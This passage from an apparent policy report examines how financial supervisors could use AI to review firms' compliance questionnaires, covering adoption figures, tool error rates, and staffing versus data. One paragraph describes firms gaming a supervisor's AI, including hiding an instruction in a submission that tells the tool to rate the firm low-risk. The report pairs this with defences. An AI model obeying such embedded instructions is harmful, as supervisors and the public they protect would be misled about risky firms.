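AI could read the 400 questionnaires and help with the desk reviews, but supervisors have adopted it more slowly than the firms they supervise. Of the 130 financial authorities in the Cambridge survey, 48% were exploring AI or not using it, 33% were running pilots and 18% were expanding their use. About three in ten were piloting or using it to detect market misconduct, and a quarter were doing so for consumer protection.

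These figures measure adoption, not accuracy. In the same survey, 63% of regulators found it difficult to measure the value of their AI. AI tools could often misread firms' submissions. When the AI Security Institute used a language model to sort tools for AI agents, people agreed with it 81% of the time. If a supervisor's tool did no better on a questionnaire with 20 answers, it would classify about four answers per firm differently from a human reader.

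A supervisor can measure how often the tool and staff disagree by having staff read 50 randomly chosen submissions without seeing the tool's results. If staff disagree with the tool on five, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 3% and 22%. But only two or three of the 50 would come from weak firms, too few to show much about whether the tool misses such firms. The supervisor should also run the tool on old submissions from firms that inspectors later found to be weak, and count how many it would have picked.

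Faster reading alone wouldn't find many more weak firms. If AI halved the time for questionnaires and desk reviews, it would free 400 staff-days, enough for ten more inspections. But only three of the 58 reviewed firms that the supervisor didn't target are weak, so ten visits among them would find 0.4 weak firms on average. AI would help much more if it improved the choice of the first 22 firms to inspect, for example by spotting that a firm's stated test date is earlier than the model's launch date.

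Firms will also learn to write answers that suit the supervisor's AI tool. In the survey, 76% of firms and 48% of regulators used OpenAI's models, so a compliance officer may be able to test a draft on much the same model as the supervisor's. The officer could ask it to find the weak answers and rewrite them until it finds none, without changing the firm's controls. A more brazen firm could hide an instruction in the document for the supervisor's tool to rate the firm as low-risk. APRA has observed such attacks, known as prompt injection, among the common threats to firms' own AI.

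Factual questions help here too, because a firm can't supply a missing test date without lying. The supervisor can remove hidden text before the tool reads a document, and have people read some submissions the tool rated highly. It should also keep the original files, so an inspector can compare a well-written answer with what staff say on site.

### Specialists or information

Supervisors who want to improve on this programme could hire more specialists or get better information about firms. There is good evidence that specialists are scarce. In the Cambridge survey, 47% of regulators named talent as a constraint on their own use of AI, and 48% named a lack of training. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The July regulation that postponed the high-risk duties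 also requires adequate resources for the AI Office but doesn't specify a number. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was still facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. APRA found that many firms' internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess AI, so supervisors also compete with firms for the same people.

The programme would find far fewer weak firms without skilled staff. If generalists carried it out and their inspections detected a weakness only 40% of the time, the number of weak firms found would fall from 7.4 to 3.7. If they also couldn't tell weak firms from sound ones in a desk review, it would fall to about 1.5, fewer than specialists would find with 50 random visits.

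Once a supervisor has enough competent staff, adding more achieves little. With another 1,200 staff-days, the supervisor could double its inspections to 60, but it would find only about one more weak firm, 8.5 instead of 7.4, because most of the weak firms on its shortlist would already be in the first 22. Better information would help more. Suppose the supervisor checks firms' answers against suppliers' customer lists, and the 80 firms it selects for desk review then include 16 weak ones instead of 12. If the desk reviews work as well as before, 12 weak firms would reach the targeted group and inspectors would find nearly ten of them, with no additional inspections.

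The survey doesn't settle whether regulators are shorter of data or talent, because 46% named data as a constraint and almost the same share named talent. An authority with one or two AI specialists should hire more first, because it needs them to make sense of better data. The supervisor in the example already has ten, so it should focus on getting supplier lists and answers it can check. An authority that supervises employers and has no list of those that use AI needs information even more urgently. Even with twice the staff and 60 random visits a year, it would reach an average of only 1.2 employers that use hiring software.
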